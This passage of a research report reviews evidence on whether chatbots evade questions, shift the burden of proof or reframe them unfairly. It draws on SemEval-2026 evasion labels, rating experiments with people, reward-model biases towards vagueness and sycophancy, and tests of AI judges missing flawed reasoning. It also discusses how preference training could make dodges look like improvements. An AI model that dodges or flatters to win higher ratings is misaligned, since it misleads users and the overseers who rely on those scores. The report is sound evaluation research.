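Readers can test for this by comparing the user's question with the one the chatbot addressed. A fair chatbot acknowledges the change, gives a reason for it that the user could dispute, and describes the user's position in a way the user would accept. With "the real question is", the chatbot acknowledges the change, but it doesn't say what was wrong with the original question, which its own claim had prompted, and it makes the user sound callous for asking. It could have said, "I can't support what I said about output in factories. I'd still favour a four-day week there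 because it gives people more time, but that's a separate argument."

A reply can both evade a question and reframe it unfairly, and a judge should be free to mark it for both. The wellbeing reply may leave the user thinking the question has been answered, while the "real question" reply may make the user feel the question wasn't worth asking.

### Hedges, neutrality and false premises

Suppose the chatbot knows of three small factory trials, and output rose in two of them and fell in the third. It could fairly report this and add, "so I wouldn't count on a gain." That hedge is part of the answer because it changes what the user should expect. "Results can vary, and every workplace is different" sounds careful, but it would be true whatever the trials had found. It fails the same test as the claim about properly run schemes and is no more informative.

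Hedging words are a poor sign of evasion. Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, describe a classifier that mistook direct but tentative answers, such as "I believe we will consider raising funds," for ambiguous ones. A person might also be unsure how to classify that answer, since the speaker has promised only to consider raising funds.

If a user asks a political question, such as whether the government should make a four-day week compulsory, the chatbot may say that it doesn't take sides and set out the main arguments. This is an open refusal, and the chatbot has made no claim about the law that it needs to defend. If it sets out the arguments without saying that it is withholding a view, the user may mistake the summary for its answer, and the reply starts to look evasive. Neutrality also doesn't excuse the chatbot from defending a claim it has already made, such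 as the one about output. A researcher would need more than one reply to judge whether a chatbot was being neutral, because it might decline to criticise one party but readily criticise another.

A question can also rest on a false premise, such as "Why did output fall in every factory that tried a four-day week?" If output rose in some of them, any straightforward explanation would concede something untrue. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* includes correcting a question among the moves that are often cooperative. The chatbot should say which premise is wrong and why, then answer what remains of the question, here by explaining why output fell where it did. If the premise is merely disputed, rejecting it is itself a claim, and the user can ask the chatbot to defend it. A correction can also be evasive, for example if the user makes a harmless mistake about the year of a trial and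 the chatbot corrects it without answering the question.

### The labels in SemEval-2026 Task 6

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which research teams built systems to classify answers from interviews with US presidents. The contest was part of SemEval, a recurring language-processing competition. The data and labels come from an earlier paper, *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024), which covers 287 interviews between 2006 and 2023. ChatGPT split questions with several parts into single ones, and human annotators checked the results and labelled the answer to each.

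The three broad "clarity" labels divide into nine "evasion" labels. The examples below are invented replies to the question about factories. The last column gives the results that *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tan and Thien, 2026) reports for its best system, which used the model Grok-4-Fast.

| Clarity | Evasion label | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Output rose in two of the three factories that tried it." | 0.73 |
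| Ambivalent | Implicit | "All the trials I know of were in offices." | 0.31 |
| Ambivalent | General | "Plenty of research supports it." | 0.32 |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "I can tell you about food factories, where output rose." | 0.13 |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Burnout is the great problem of our time." | 0.30 |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Factories are interesting, because their staff would love a long weekend." | 0.31 |
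| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I'd rather not discuss particular industries." | 0.72 |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know of any." | 0.82 |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean output per hour or per week?" | 1.00 |

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of a system's uses of a label that were right, and recall is the share of the replies deserving that label that the system found:

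F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tan and Thien's system detected dodging with a precision of 0.83 but a recall of only 0.19, for an F1 score of 0.30. When it labelled a reply a dodge, it was usually right, but it missed about four in five dodges.

The labels measure clarity rather than fairness. An implicit reply answers the question indirectly, and in the three kinds of clear non-reply the speaker is open about not answering, so none of these is evasion as defined above. Dodging and deflection usually are evasion, as are some general and partial replies. In the 2024 data, 69% of the answers had a label other than "explicit", but only 31% were dodging or deflection. No label covers demanding that the questioner prove the opposite, or rejecting a false premise. An older list of political non-replies, which Thomas and colleagues reproduce, includes "attacks the question",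 and a judge who followed it could easily penalise a fair correction.

### How well people and systems apply them

Three annotators without expertise in politics trained for a week with a specialist in political discourse, then independently labelled 317 of the question-answer pairs. Thomas and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.64 for the three clarity labels and 0.48 for the nine evasion labels.

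The annotators almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97). They had more trouble telling dodging from declining to answer (0.77) and clear replies from ambivalent ones (0.65), and the most trouble telling explicit answers from ones that were too general (0.58). This suggests that, in the test for evasion, people will agree more readily on whether a speaker openly refused than on whether a vague reply contains an answer.

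The competition scores systems by averaging F1 across the labels, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. The winning team, TeleAI, scored 0.89 on clarity and 0.68 on evasion, and the runner-up on evasion scored 0.61. The organisers' baseline system originally matched the winner's 0.68 on evasion, but Tan and Thien give a revised figure of 0.57. TeleAI's system first picked out the open non-replies and then sorted the rest, using definitions and examples of the labels that were easiest to confuse. It also derived its clarity labels from its evasion labels instead of predicting them directly.

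Asking a capable model for the labels worked less well. Prahallad, Choudarypally and colleagues (2026) tried several prompts with GPT-5.2 in *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering*. At best, the model matched the human evasion label 34% of the time and the clarity label 64% of the time. Newer models may do better, but we can't expect a system to match labels closely when the annotators disagreed about them.

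The systems had trouble with much the same distinctions as the annotators. In *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026) found that the main error of their system, which came third on evasion, was confusing clear replies with ambivalent ones, in both directions. The same confusion accounted for about two thirds of the errors in Syed and Pedersen's classifier, which never mistook a clear non-reply for a clear reply. On the finer labels, Tan and Thien's system labelled 42% of implicit answers as explicit. It mostly labelled the dodges it missed as implicit, general or deflecting, so it often detected a hinted answer where the annotators found none.

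Some of these mistakes come from missing knowledge. Thomas and colleagues give the example of someone who is asked whether the Federal Reserve made the right move and replies that Bernanke is doing a great job. A model that doesn't know that Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve will mistake this answer for evasion. All the models they tested did better on exchanges that named no one, and the difference was largest for the smaller models.

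These error rates come from interviews with presidents and may not carry over to chatbots. If they did, a researcher who used a system like Tan and Thien's to compare a chatbot before and after preference training would count open refusals fairly reliably but miss most of the dodges. Training that replaced refusals with dodges could then look like an improvement.

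## Do people notice unfair moves and mark them down?

If raters notice unfair moves and dislike them, their choices should teach a model to argue fairly. Between 1995 and 2008, van Eemeren and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam ran about 50 small experiments to test whether ordinary people share the rules of critical discussion. They showed short dialogues to people with no training in argumentation, many of them Dutch secondary-school pupils, and asked them to rate the last reply in each from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Some of the replies were fair, and the others covered 24 kinds of fallacy.

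With few exceptions, people rated the fallacies as unreasonable and the fair replies as reasonable. They rated threats of violence the least reasonable, and also rated direct personal attacks poorly. In one such attack, reproduced in *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002), one speaker says that a Ford drives better, and the other answers, "How would you know? You don't know the first thing about cars."

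Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2005), in *Ordinary Language Users' Assessments of Misuse of Argument Schemes*, compared four subtler fallacies with fair arguments of a similar kind:

| Fallacy | Example | Average rating | Fair counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from consequences | The sun will never burn up, because life on earth would then be impossible. | 2.64 | 5.03 |
| Appeal to popular opinion | Amsterdam has the most crime in the country, because everybody says so. | 2.77 | 5.02 |
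| Slippery slope | If you drop chewing gum, the streets will end up too filthy to walk in safely. | 3.31 | 4.97 |
| False analogy | Football should change its rules to please spectators, because companies change their products to please customers. | 3.41 | 5.02 |

The same four tests included some burden shifting, which received average ratings between 2.09 and 2.84, about as low as those for a direct personal attack. If raters recognised burden shifting in a chatbot's reply, they would probably mark it down.

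The clearest exception was the "you too" reply. For example, one researcher says that another should have given some figures as percentages, and the other replies that the critic's own statistics are no better. Average ratings for replies like this ranged from 3.55 to 4.05, close to the middle of the scale. Van Eemeren and colleagues think this makes sense, because we expect people's words and deeds to be consistent. In scientific discussions, where a critic's own failings don't affect whether the criticism is right, people did rate the move as unreasonable.

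People also had trouble with one version of the argument from consequences, which rejects a claim because it implies something unwelcome. They did not reliably rate it differently from a closely similar but valid argument that rejects a claim because it implies something false.

### Refusing to defend a claim

The experiment in *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* tested what people think of someone who won't defend a standpoint. Seventy pupils aged 17 and 18 rated 32 two-turn dialogues. A short introduction gave each speaker's position and, where possible, left out who had raised the subject, in case pupils thought that person should argue first.

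In 16 of the dialogues, the last speaker refused to give reasons and told the other to prove their case. These came in four groups of four:

- **Accusations.** Someone accused of cheating on a partner declines to prove their innocence. This is fair.
- **New plans.** Someone who opposes a change, like Peter in the dispute over the speed limit, demands reasons from the person proposing it and gives none.
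- **Common beliefs.** Someone who thinks that English is easier for Dutch pupils than French asks the other to explain why French would be easier.
- **Neutral claims.** Someone who thinks a politician unsuitable for parliament asks the other to explain why the politician would be suitable.

Of the other 16 dialogues, ten were fair and six contained fallacies from earlier experiments. The researchers used those six to check that these pupils responded as previous groups had. The fair replies were as blunt as the unfair ones, so bluntness alone could not explain a difference in the ratings.

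The pupils rated the ten fair dialogues almost 5.7 on average and the accused partner's refusal about as highly. They rated the other three kinds of refusal as unreasonable. The fair and unfair refusals were worded much the same, so the pupils had to consider whether the speaker could reasonably have supplied a defence.

The pupils rated refusals to defend a neutral claim more harshly than refusals to defend the status quo or a common belief. The rules don't make this distinction. If raters share this leniency, a chatbot would be marked down less for refusing to defend a conventional view than an unusual one. Half the pupils read versions in which the speaker justified the refusal, for instance by pointing out that the other person was proposing the change, but their ratings did not differ significantly from the other pupils' ratings.

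These refusals were easy to spot because the introduction told pupils that each speaker had a position, and the last speaker flatly declined to support theirs. A chatbot's refusal could be harder to spot if it came in a friendly reply, after two paragraphs of relevant facts.

### What the ratings leave open

The Amsterdam researchers tested only four of the ten rules: the freedom, burden of proof, argument scheme and closure rules (Zenker, 2010, *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways?*). They didn't test the relevance and standpoint rules, which matter most for evasion and reframing. Their results support the idea that people object to burden shifting, but they don't show how people judge a defence that misses the point or an attack on a position nobody took.

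Zenker also describes the dialogues as nearly trivial and expects the pattern not to hold with more realistic ones. Van Eemeren and colleagues made each fallacy as obvious as they could because they wanted to know what people think of fallacies, not how well they detect them. Low ratings in these experiments are therefore good evidence that people disapprove of these moves, but weak evidence that they would notice them elsewhere.

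Zenker also objects to averaging the ratings. A seven-point scale puts replies in order, but an average also assumes that the steps between points are equal, and people may not see the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 5 to 6. This makes small differences hard to interpret. It is less of a worry for gaps of two points or more, which most of the clear fallacies produced.

De Angelis (2012), in *The Conventional Validity of Pragma-Dialectical Theory*, questions what people meant when they rated a reply "unreasonable". In one dialogue, a child asks for a bigger allowance and the parent answers, "If you nag about that once more I'll box your ears." Pragma-dialecticians object that the threat stops the child from putting forward a standpoint, but a respondent might mark the reply down simply because they think parents shouldn't hit children. Van Eemeren and colleagues adjusted some of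 their results for politeness, but De Angelis argues that people may also have been reacting to bad logic or some other kind of unfairness. Most respondents could not explain what was wrong with the replies they marked down.

Why raters reject an unfair move matters for preference training, because the reason affects which other moves they would reject. A rater who rejects a threat for being rude has still rejected it, but if people dislike fallacies mainly when they are rude, a courteous chatbot could commit many of them without being marked down. The burden-of-proof experiment offers some reassurance, because its fair replies were as blunt as its unfair ones.

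People's own opinions also affected their ratings. De Angelis discusses two dialogues in which a speaker declares a subject closed, one about a claim that white people are more intelligent than black people and the other about the law on euthanasia. Both speakers break the freedom rule, but respondents found only the second refusal unreasonable. The Amsterdam team thought that people had overlooked the first breach because they agreed with the speaker. De Angelis suggests that they may have noticed it and decided that the claim didn't deserve a discussion. Either way, raters may be less likely to penalise an unfair move that supports a conclusion they like.

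### Fallacies in disguise

To test whether fallacies succeed by resembling fair moves, the Amsterdam researchers wrote open and disguised versions of several fallacies.

It is fair to question people's expertise when they rely on it in an argument. *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012) describes two experiments with personal attacks that imitated such questions. People rated these attacks as less unreasonable than open ones.

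Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2015), in *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, did the same with threats. In one open threat, an employee who wants a promotion mentions knowing about the employer's "creative" tax returns. Disguised threats were phrased as friendly advice, and somebody else would bring about the bad outcome. In one, an actress hates her costume, and the stage manager advises her to wear it because it would be such a nuisance to have to find another lead. The researchers gave 42 dialogues to 93 pupils, then repeated the test with 128 older students and new dialogues.

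In *And then you are left holding the baby!*, van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) studied arguments from consequences. Thirty-one adults rated 35 dialogues, five of each of seven types. In one example, where the argument is disguised, Sanne and Alex discuss whether men are more rational than women. Sanne says that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because that would give men an unfair advantage when they apply for jobs. Her reason would support a recommendation about how to talk, but it has no bearing on whether men are more rational. The phrase "cannot be seen as" hides this problem because it can be read as either a recommendation or a factual claim.

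The table compares the average ratings. The "fair" column gives the score for sound arguments of the kind that the disguised fallacy imitated.

| Experiment | Open | Disguised | Fair | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, 93 pupils | 2.81 | 4.39 | 5.74 | 54% |
| Threats, 128 students | 2.74 | 3.76 | 5.58 | 36% |
| Arguments from consequences, 31 adults | 2.10 | 3.13 | 5.58 | 30% |

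The last column is

(disguised − open) / (fair − open)

and it relies on the assumption about equal steps that Zenker questions. In the study of consequences, sound arguments of other kinds averaged 5.10, so the disguised fallacies fell well short of those too.

Disguise therefore reduced the penalty by roughly a third to a half, but didn't remove it. On these averages, people choosing between a disguised fallacy and a fair argument would still tend to prefer the fair one. Van Eemeren and colleagues suggest that a modest appearance of reasonableness is probably enough for an arguer to get away with a threat. They didn't test this, and it depends on the competing reply. A disguised threat that scores 4.39 could beat a clumsy reply but would probably lose to a good one.

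The participants also had some help, because the researchers asked them to judge how reasonable each reply was. Someone choosing the better of two chatbot replies may not be thinking about reasonableness.

Of the arguments in these experiments, Sanne's is the closest to reframing, because it replaces a claim about the facts with one about how to speak. Van Eemeren and Garssen count the change of standpoint and the ambiguity as two further fallacies, though they note that her wording leaves unclear which standpoint she holds. With 31 participants and five disguised dialogues, the result is suggestive at best, but it indicates that people judge an argument more favorably when an unannounced change of issue makes its reasons seem to fit.

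### Distorted positions

Experiments on the straw man are rare. In 2009 the psychologist George Bizer and colleagues found that people were more likely to be persuaded by a straw man in a political exchange when the issue had little personal relevance to them. This is worrying for preference training, because raters judge other people's conversations and often have no stake in the subject.

Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) ran three experiments in French on how wording affects whether people accept a straw man. Participants judged whether a reply was coherent and proportionate, and whether they agreed with the speaker. A straw man was more acceptable when it distorted one of the opponent's arguments than when it distorted the opponent's standpoint. It was also more acceptable without the word *puisque* ("since"), which signals that the speaker is attributing a view to someone else.

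The third experiment compared distortions that stayed close to the opponent's words with looser ones. For example, when someone argued that having a child is expensive, people more readily accepted a reply that turned this into "financial ruin" than one that accused the person of caring only about money. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the familiar wording leads people to read less carefully.

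These comparisons give reason to expect that raters are most likely to miss a distortion when it is small, concerns a supporting point, and appears in a reply that repeats much of what the user said. But each comparison was between two straw men, so they don't show whether people would choose a good straw man over a fair objection.

### Dodged questions

*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) provides the best evidence on evasion. It describes a staged political debate in which a speaker always gave the same answer, about the need for universal health care. Some people heard the moderator ask about health care, while others heard a question about illegal drug use, which made the same answer a dodge. Afterwards, everyone was given four questions and chose the one they thought the speaker had been asked, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

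In Study 1, 333 people watched a four-minute clip online. Among those with no special instructions, 88% identified the question after a straight answer, but only 39% did so after the dodge. Many of the rest believed that the moderator had asked about health care. Instructions made a large difference:

| What viewers had to attend to | Right after a straight answer | Right after a dodge |
|---|---|---|
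| Nothing in particular | 88% | 39% |
| Whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| Whether the speakers answered the questions | (not reported separately) | 69% |

Rogers and Norton argue that people normally listen with the second question in mind. They suggest that we size up a speaker automatically and have little attention left for checking relevance. They point out that the results for the first two groups did not differ significantly after a dodge, but this is weak support, because each group had only about 50 people and the gap was 14 percentage points. The effect of telling people to look for dodges is much clearer. A developer could give raters the same instruction, though nearly a third of the viewers who received it still got the question wrong.

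Study 2 added a blatant dodge, in which the moderator asked about the War on Terror and the speaker talked about health care. The 243 listeners also rated, from 1 to 6, how much they liked and trusted the speaker and how honest and capable he seemed. Study 3, with 275 people, added a version of the straight answer that used the same words but had plenty of pauses, "um"s and "uh"s.

| Reply | Study 2: recalled the question | Study 2: speaker's rating | Study 3: recalled the question | Study 3: speaker's rating |
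|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent straight answer | 82% | 3.46 | 84% | 3.31 |
| Fluent dodge to a similar topic | 54% | 3.28 | 67% | 3.24 |
| Fluent dodge to a distant topic | 70% | 2.75 | – | – |
| Halting straight answer | – | – | 84% | 2.78 |

The blatant dodge lowered the speaker's rating by about 0.7 points. The subtler one lowered it so little that the difference could easily be chance, and he was rated clearly higher for it than for the halting answer. People rewarded fluency and failed to penalise the subtler evasion, but they didn't reward evasion itself, since the fluent straight answer was rated at least as highly as the dodge. A model trained on such judgements could still become more evasive if its dodges tended to be more fluent than its straight answers.

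People who remembered the question tended to rate the speaker lower when his dodge was blatant (a correlation of −0.49), but memory and ratings were almost unrelated when the dodge was subtler (0.08). Someone can remember that the question was about drugs and still feel that a good speech on health care was close enough.

In Study 4, some of the 288 participants could see the text of the question while the speaker answered. After a dodge, 88% of them identified the question, compared with 39% of those who had no text. Raters of chatbot replies usually have the prompt on screen and can reread it and the reply, so they should rarely forget the question. In an earlier check, 94% of people who just read the health-care speech could tell which question it suited.

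But Rogers and Norton didn't ask people in Study 4 to rate the speaker, so we don't know whether seeing the question made them rate a dodge lower. People could also identify the question, which was on the screen throughout, without comparing it with the answer. And the dodge in that study switched topics, which may be easier to notice than a dodge within one topic. If a user asks about factory output and the chatbot talks about the wellbeing of factory staff, a rater who glances at the prompt will see that both concern factories and may miss the dodge. Rogers and Norton similarly expect that a vague television caption, such as "the economy", could even help a politician who answers a different question about the economy.

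### Who seems to have written it

Raters' standards for an argument may also depend on who they think wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people in the United States a brief introduction to fallacies, then asked each to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories on a scale of 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy. Participants saw either one of four labels on every comment or no label. Regardless of the label, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

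Fair comments averaged 3.84, and the label hardly affected them. It had a large effect on the fallacious ones:

| Label | Fallacious comments | Penalty compared with fair comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| AI | 2.53 | 1.31 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 1.25 |
| Human | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 0.47 |

People were as strict without a label as with an AI label, so the effect looks like leniency towards human authors, not suspicion of AI. Participants who thought a human had led the writing also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits Nahar and colleagues' view that the label encouraged them to read less critically. These participants were no less confident in their ratings.

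Raters who compare chatbot replies normally know a model wrote them, so they should be closer to the strict groups. The result is more troubling for someone who reads a chatbot's argument under a person's name. The study is also limited as evidence about evasion, because its eight fallacies included hasty generalisation and the appeal to tradition but not burden shifting or the straw man. The closest to a change of subject was the appeal to worse problems. Participants also knew they were looking for bad logic, and half of what they read contained some.

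Nahar and colleagues gave the same task to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels made little difference to the models. On average, the models scored fallacious comments lower than people did, and Nahar and colleagues call them generally stricter. But the gap in scores between good and bad arguments is what matters for training, and it was 1.24 for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. People who saw no label had a larger gap, 1.44.

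### From rating one reply to choosing between two

All of these experiments asked people to judge replies one at a time, whereas raters for preference training often choose between two. Seeing both could make evasion easier to catch. For example, a rater reading a warm reply about children's confidence may forget that a teacher had asked about a comparison group. A second reply that begins "No" would remind the rater that the first didn't answer the question. Seeing two replies doesn't help in this way if both dodge the question.

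Fairness can also count for less when people pick the better of two replies than when they rate reasonableness alone, because they have to weigh it against clarity, tone, detail and length. Someone might rate a reply as slightly unreasonable and still choose it.

Rogers and Norton's ratings are the closest to an overall preference, because they combine liking, trust, honesty and capability. Their averages and standard deviations allow a rough conversion into choices. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen rating of reply A is higher than one of reply B is

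Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²))

where SD is the standard deviation and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. This gives:

- a 65% chance that the straight answer beats the blatant dodge,
- a 52–54% chance that it beats the subtler dodge,
- a 61% chance that the fluent dodge beats the halting answer.

Different people rated each speaker and nobody saw two replies together, so these figures don't come from real choices between replies. But the direction matters more than the exact figures, because training exaggerates whichever way raters lean. When the two replies were equally fluent, people leaned towards the straight answer, if they leaned at all, and training on that preference would make dodges rarer. But they leaned clearly towards the dodge when the straight answer was less fluent.

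Chatbots don't stammer, so they have no exact equivalent of the halting speaker. The closest may be an answer that admits a gap, such as "I only know of three small trials, and they disagree." A rater might take this as a sign of honesty or of ignorance. We can't tell which from Rogers and Norton's study, because their speaker used the same confident words in both versions.

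## Do reward models and AI judges favour unfair moves?

No published study appears to have scored evasive, burden-shifting or reframed replies with reward models, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured how reward models respond to related features, such as vagueness and flattery, and whether AI judges detect faulty reasoning.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which took requests that a chatbot might refuse as risky and compared a full answer with several kinds of refusal. One kind, "partial compliance", is a deliberately vague reply that looks cooperative and never mentions refusing, so it counts as evasion. The 480 participants liked full answers best, but partial compliance more than halved their negative reactions compared with a flat refusal. The six reward models in the study scored this kind of evasion too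 low relative to people's reactions.

This doesn't show how reward models compare evasion with a direct answer. A reward model could score a clear refusal above an evasive reply and still score the evasive reply above an honest answer that admits a weakness. Developers also train models to refuse risky requests, which may have raised the scores of clear refusals, but a teacher's question about whether a trial had a comparison group isn't risky.

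### Does the score depend on the question?

A reward model can penalise a dodge only if its score depends on how the reply relates to the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this with reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Deleting the problem generally changed the scores less than deleting half the steps of the solution. In one test, a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Its picks were right 66.5% of the time when it had the problem and 66.1% when it didn't, compared with 64.4% without any selection.

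The scores did change more when Xu and colleagues swapped in a different problem, and most when they altered the numbers in the original one, so these reward models could detect some mismatches. But a mathematical solution usually repeats much of the problem, so deleting the problem removes little information. An evasive reply doesn't repeat the question, so someone who saw only a reply about the wellbeing of factory staff couldn't tell that the user had asked about output.

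These reward models also learned from right and wrong answers instead of people's preferences. The result is a good reason to try the same deletion on preference-trained reward models, but it doesn't show how they would score a dodge.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on preference-trained reward models. It covers five features of replies: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

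The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, which need specific answers.

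GPT-4o wrote a reply to each question, rewrote it to add more of the feature, then rewrote it again to take the feature back out. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting may change other qualities, such as polish. For vagueness, one version touched on many aspects without detail, while the other went deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. For example, a vague reply about the benefits of exercise might mention weight, health and wellbeing, while a specific one might explain how losing visceral fat lowers the risk of diabetes.

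Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which reply they preferred. Crowd workers did this for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because many of the questions required expertise. They then calculated two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature gets the higher score.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the human majority's.

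The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained all of them on the same collection of preference data, called Skywork. These are the averages:

| Feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 13% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
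| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 41% |

To see how bad the result for jargon is, suppose that a reward model picked the jargon-heavy reply at random 47.5% of the time. It would disagree with people on

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49%

of the pairs. The actual reward models disagreed with people slightly more often than that, so their choices said almost nothing about which replies people would prefer.

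With only 100 pairs, a skew of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points for any one reward model, so it is hard to be sure that the reward models favoured long or vague replies at all. There is stronger evidence that they favoured such replies more than people did, because the gap for length was 26 points. For vagueness, though, the people were three researchers who knew what they were testing, and crowd workers might have liked the vague replies more.

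### Preferences that people don't have

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with being chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's. On average, the reward models favoured features that people slightly disfavoured, which is more than an exaggeration of human taste.

Raters may therefore dislike an unfair move and still produce data that leads a reward model to favour it. The experiments in which people marked down fallacies can't rule this out, because the fault may arise when the reward model learns from the raters' choices.

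The researchers examined 2,500 pairs of replies from the Skywork data. When only one reply contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one was structured, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. But in the rewritten pairs, where the versions differed mainly in jargon, people chose the jargon-heavy reply only 20.9% of the time.

A likely explanation is that jargon often appears in well-informed replies, so annotators who choose a reply for its content often choose jargon too. The reward model is trained on these choices, which don't record whether annotators liked the content or the jargon. The same could happen with evasion and fluency. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people notice a feature more easily when little else differs between the replies. Raters doing ordinary work might then fail to penalise jargon that they would dislike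 if they noticed it.

Vagueness is harder to explain. Its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, so the annotators had apparently not favoured vague replies. The researchers speculate that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false, but their analysis gives this little support. The reward models may have responded to something that accompanies vagueness, such as covering many aspects of a topic.

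Some disagreement between reward models and people may come from unreliable human labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small, older reward model trained on 160,800 pairs of replies from Anthropic. In 26% of those pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. When GPT-4 Turbo labelled the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, it agreed with people on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both before and after this training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both times.

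Revel and colleagues also found that eloquence raised a reply's score by 0.81 points when the other features they measured were equal, down from 1.40 points before training on Anthropic's pairs. Training on these human choices thus weakened a preference for eloquence that the reward model had learned from earlier data.

### Retraining the reward models

Extra examples might correct a reward model that has learned a mistaken association. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither reply had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected reply. They made between 500 and 1,000 of these altered pairs for each feature, then trained the reward models further on them, with the original chosen reply still marked as the better one.

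| Feature | Change in skew (percentage points) | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −30 | −23 |
| Jargon | −26 | −17 |
| Length | −15 | −3 |
| Structure | −10 | +5 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +4 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance would explain. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models already favoured the feature no more than people did, so pushing them to favour it less did not help.

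The retraining result supports the idea that the reward models learned some of these preferences from the data. It doesn't show that they learned when a feature is bad, because the feature always appeared in the losing reply in the new pairs. If a developer used similar pairs to discourage evasion, the reward model might learn to mark down a phrase such as "it depends", even when the honest answer does depend on something. To avoid this, the new pairs would need to include fair replies with similar wording.

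### Which features break a rule of discussion?

Most of these features are matters of style, though some can become unfair in context:

| Feature | Rule it can break | When |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | – |
| Structure | None | – |
| Jargon | Usage | The terms stop the user from understanding or questioning a claim. |
| Sycophancy | Relevance | The chatbot offers praise in place of a reason. |
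| Vagueness | Usage or burden of proof | The wording is too loose to challenge, or the chatbot never supplies the evidence that the user asked for. |

Of the five features, vagueness is the closest to evasion. The vague reply about exercise answers the question, because a reader can tell which benefits it names. The same reply would be evasive if the user had asked by how much exercise lowers blood pressure. The finding on vagueness is a reason to suspect that reward models score evasive replies too highly, but the study didn't check whether the vague replies left the questions unanswered. None of the five features resembles burden shifting or reframing.

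### Do AI judges notice bad reasoning?

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges chose the sycophantic reply roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They also chose vague replies more often than people did.

The earlier findings on length may no longer apply to current AI judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (October 2026) tested seven language models as judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, rewarded padding, but all five models from 2026 penalised it. The study did not include reward models.

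One of its tests measured fallacy oversight, which means judging an answer by its conclusion and missing a flaw in the reasoning. The judges compared two correct answers to the same question, one better explained than the other. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the better answer so that its reasoning made no sense but its conclusion stayed the same. One rewritten answer uses unicorn horns and a dragon's scale to work out the price of a pen, and still reaches the correct price. A judge who preferred the better answer before the rewrite should now prefer the other one.

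Lukassen and colleagues counted the verdicts that stayed the same and subtracted the share that changed by chance when they simply sent the original prompt again. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept 11% of its verdicts after the rewrite and changed about 1% on repetition, so it overlooked about 10 flaws per 100. The results were:

| Judge | Flaws overlooked per 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
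| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 |

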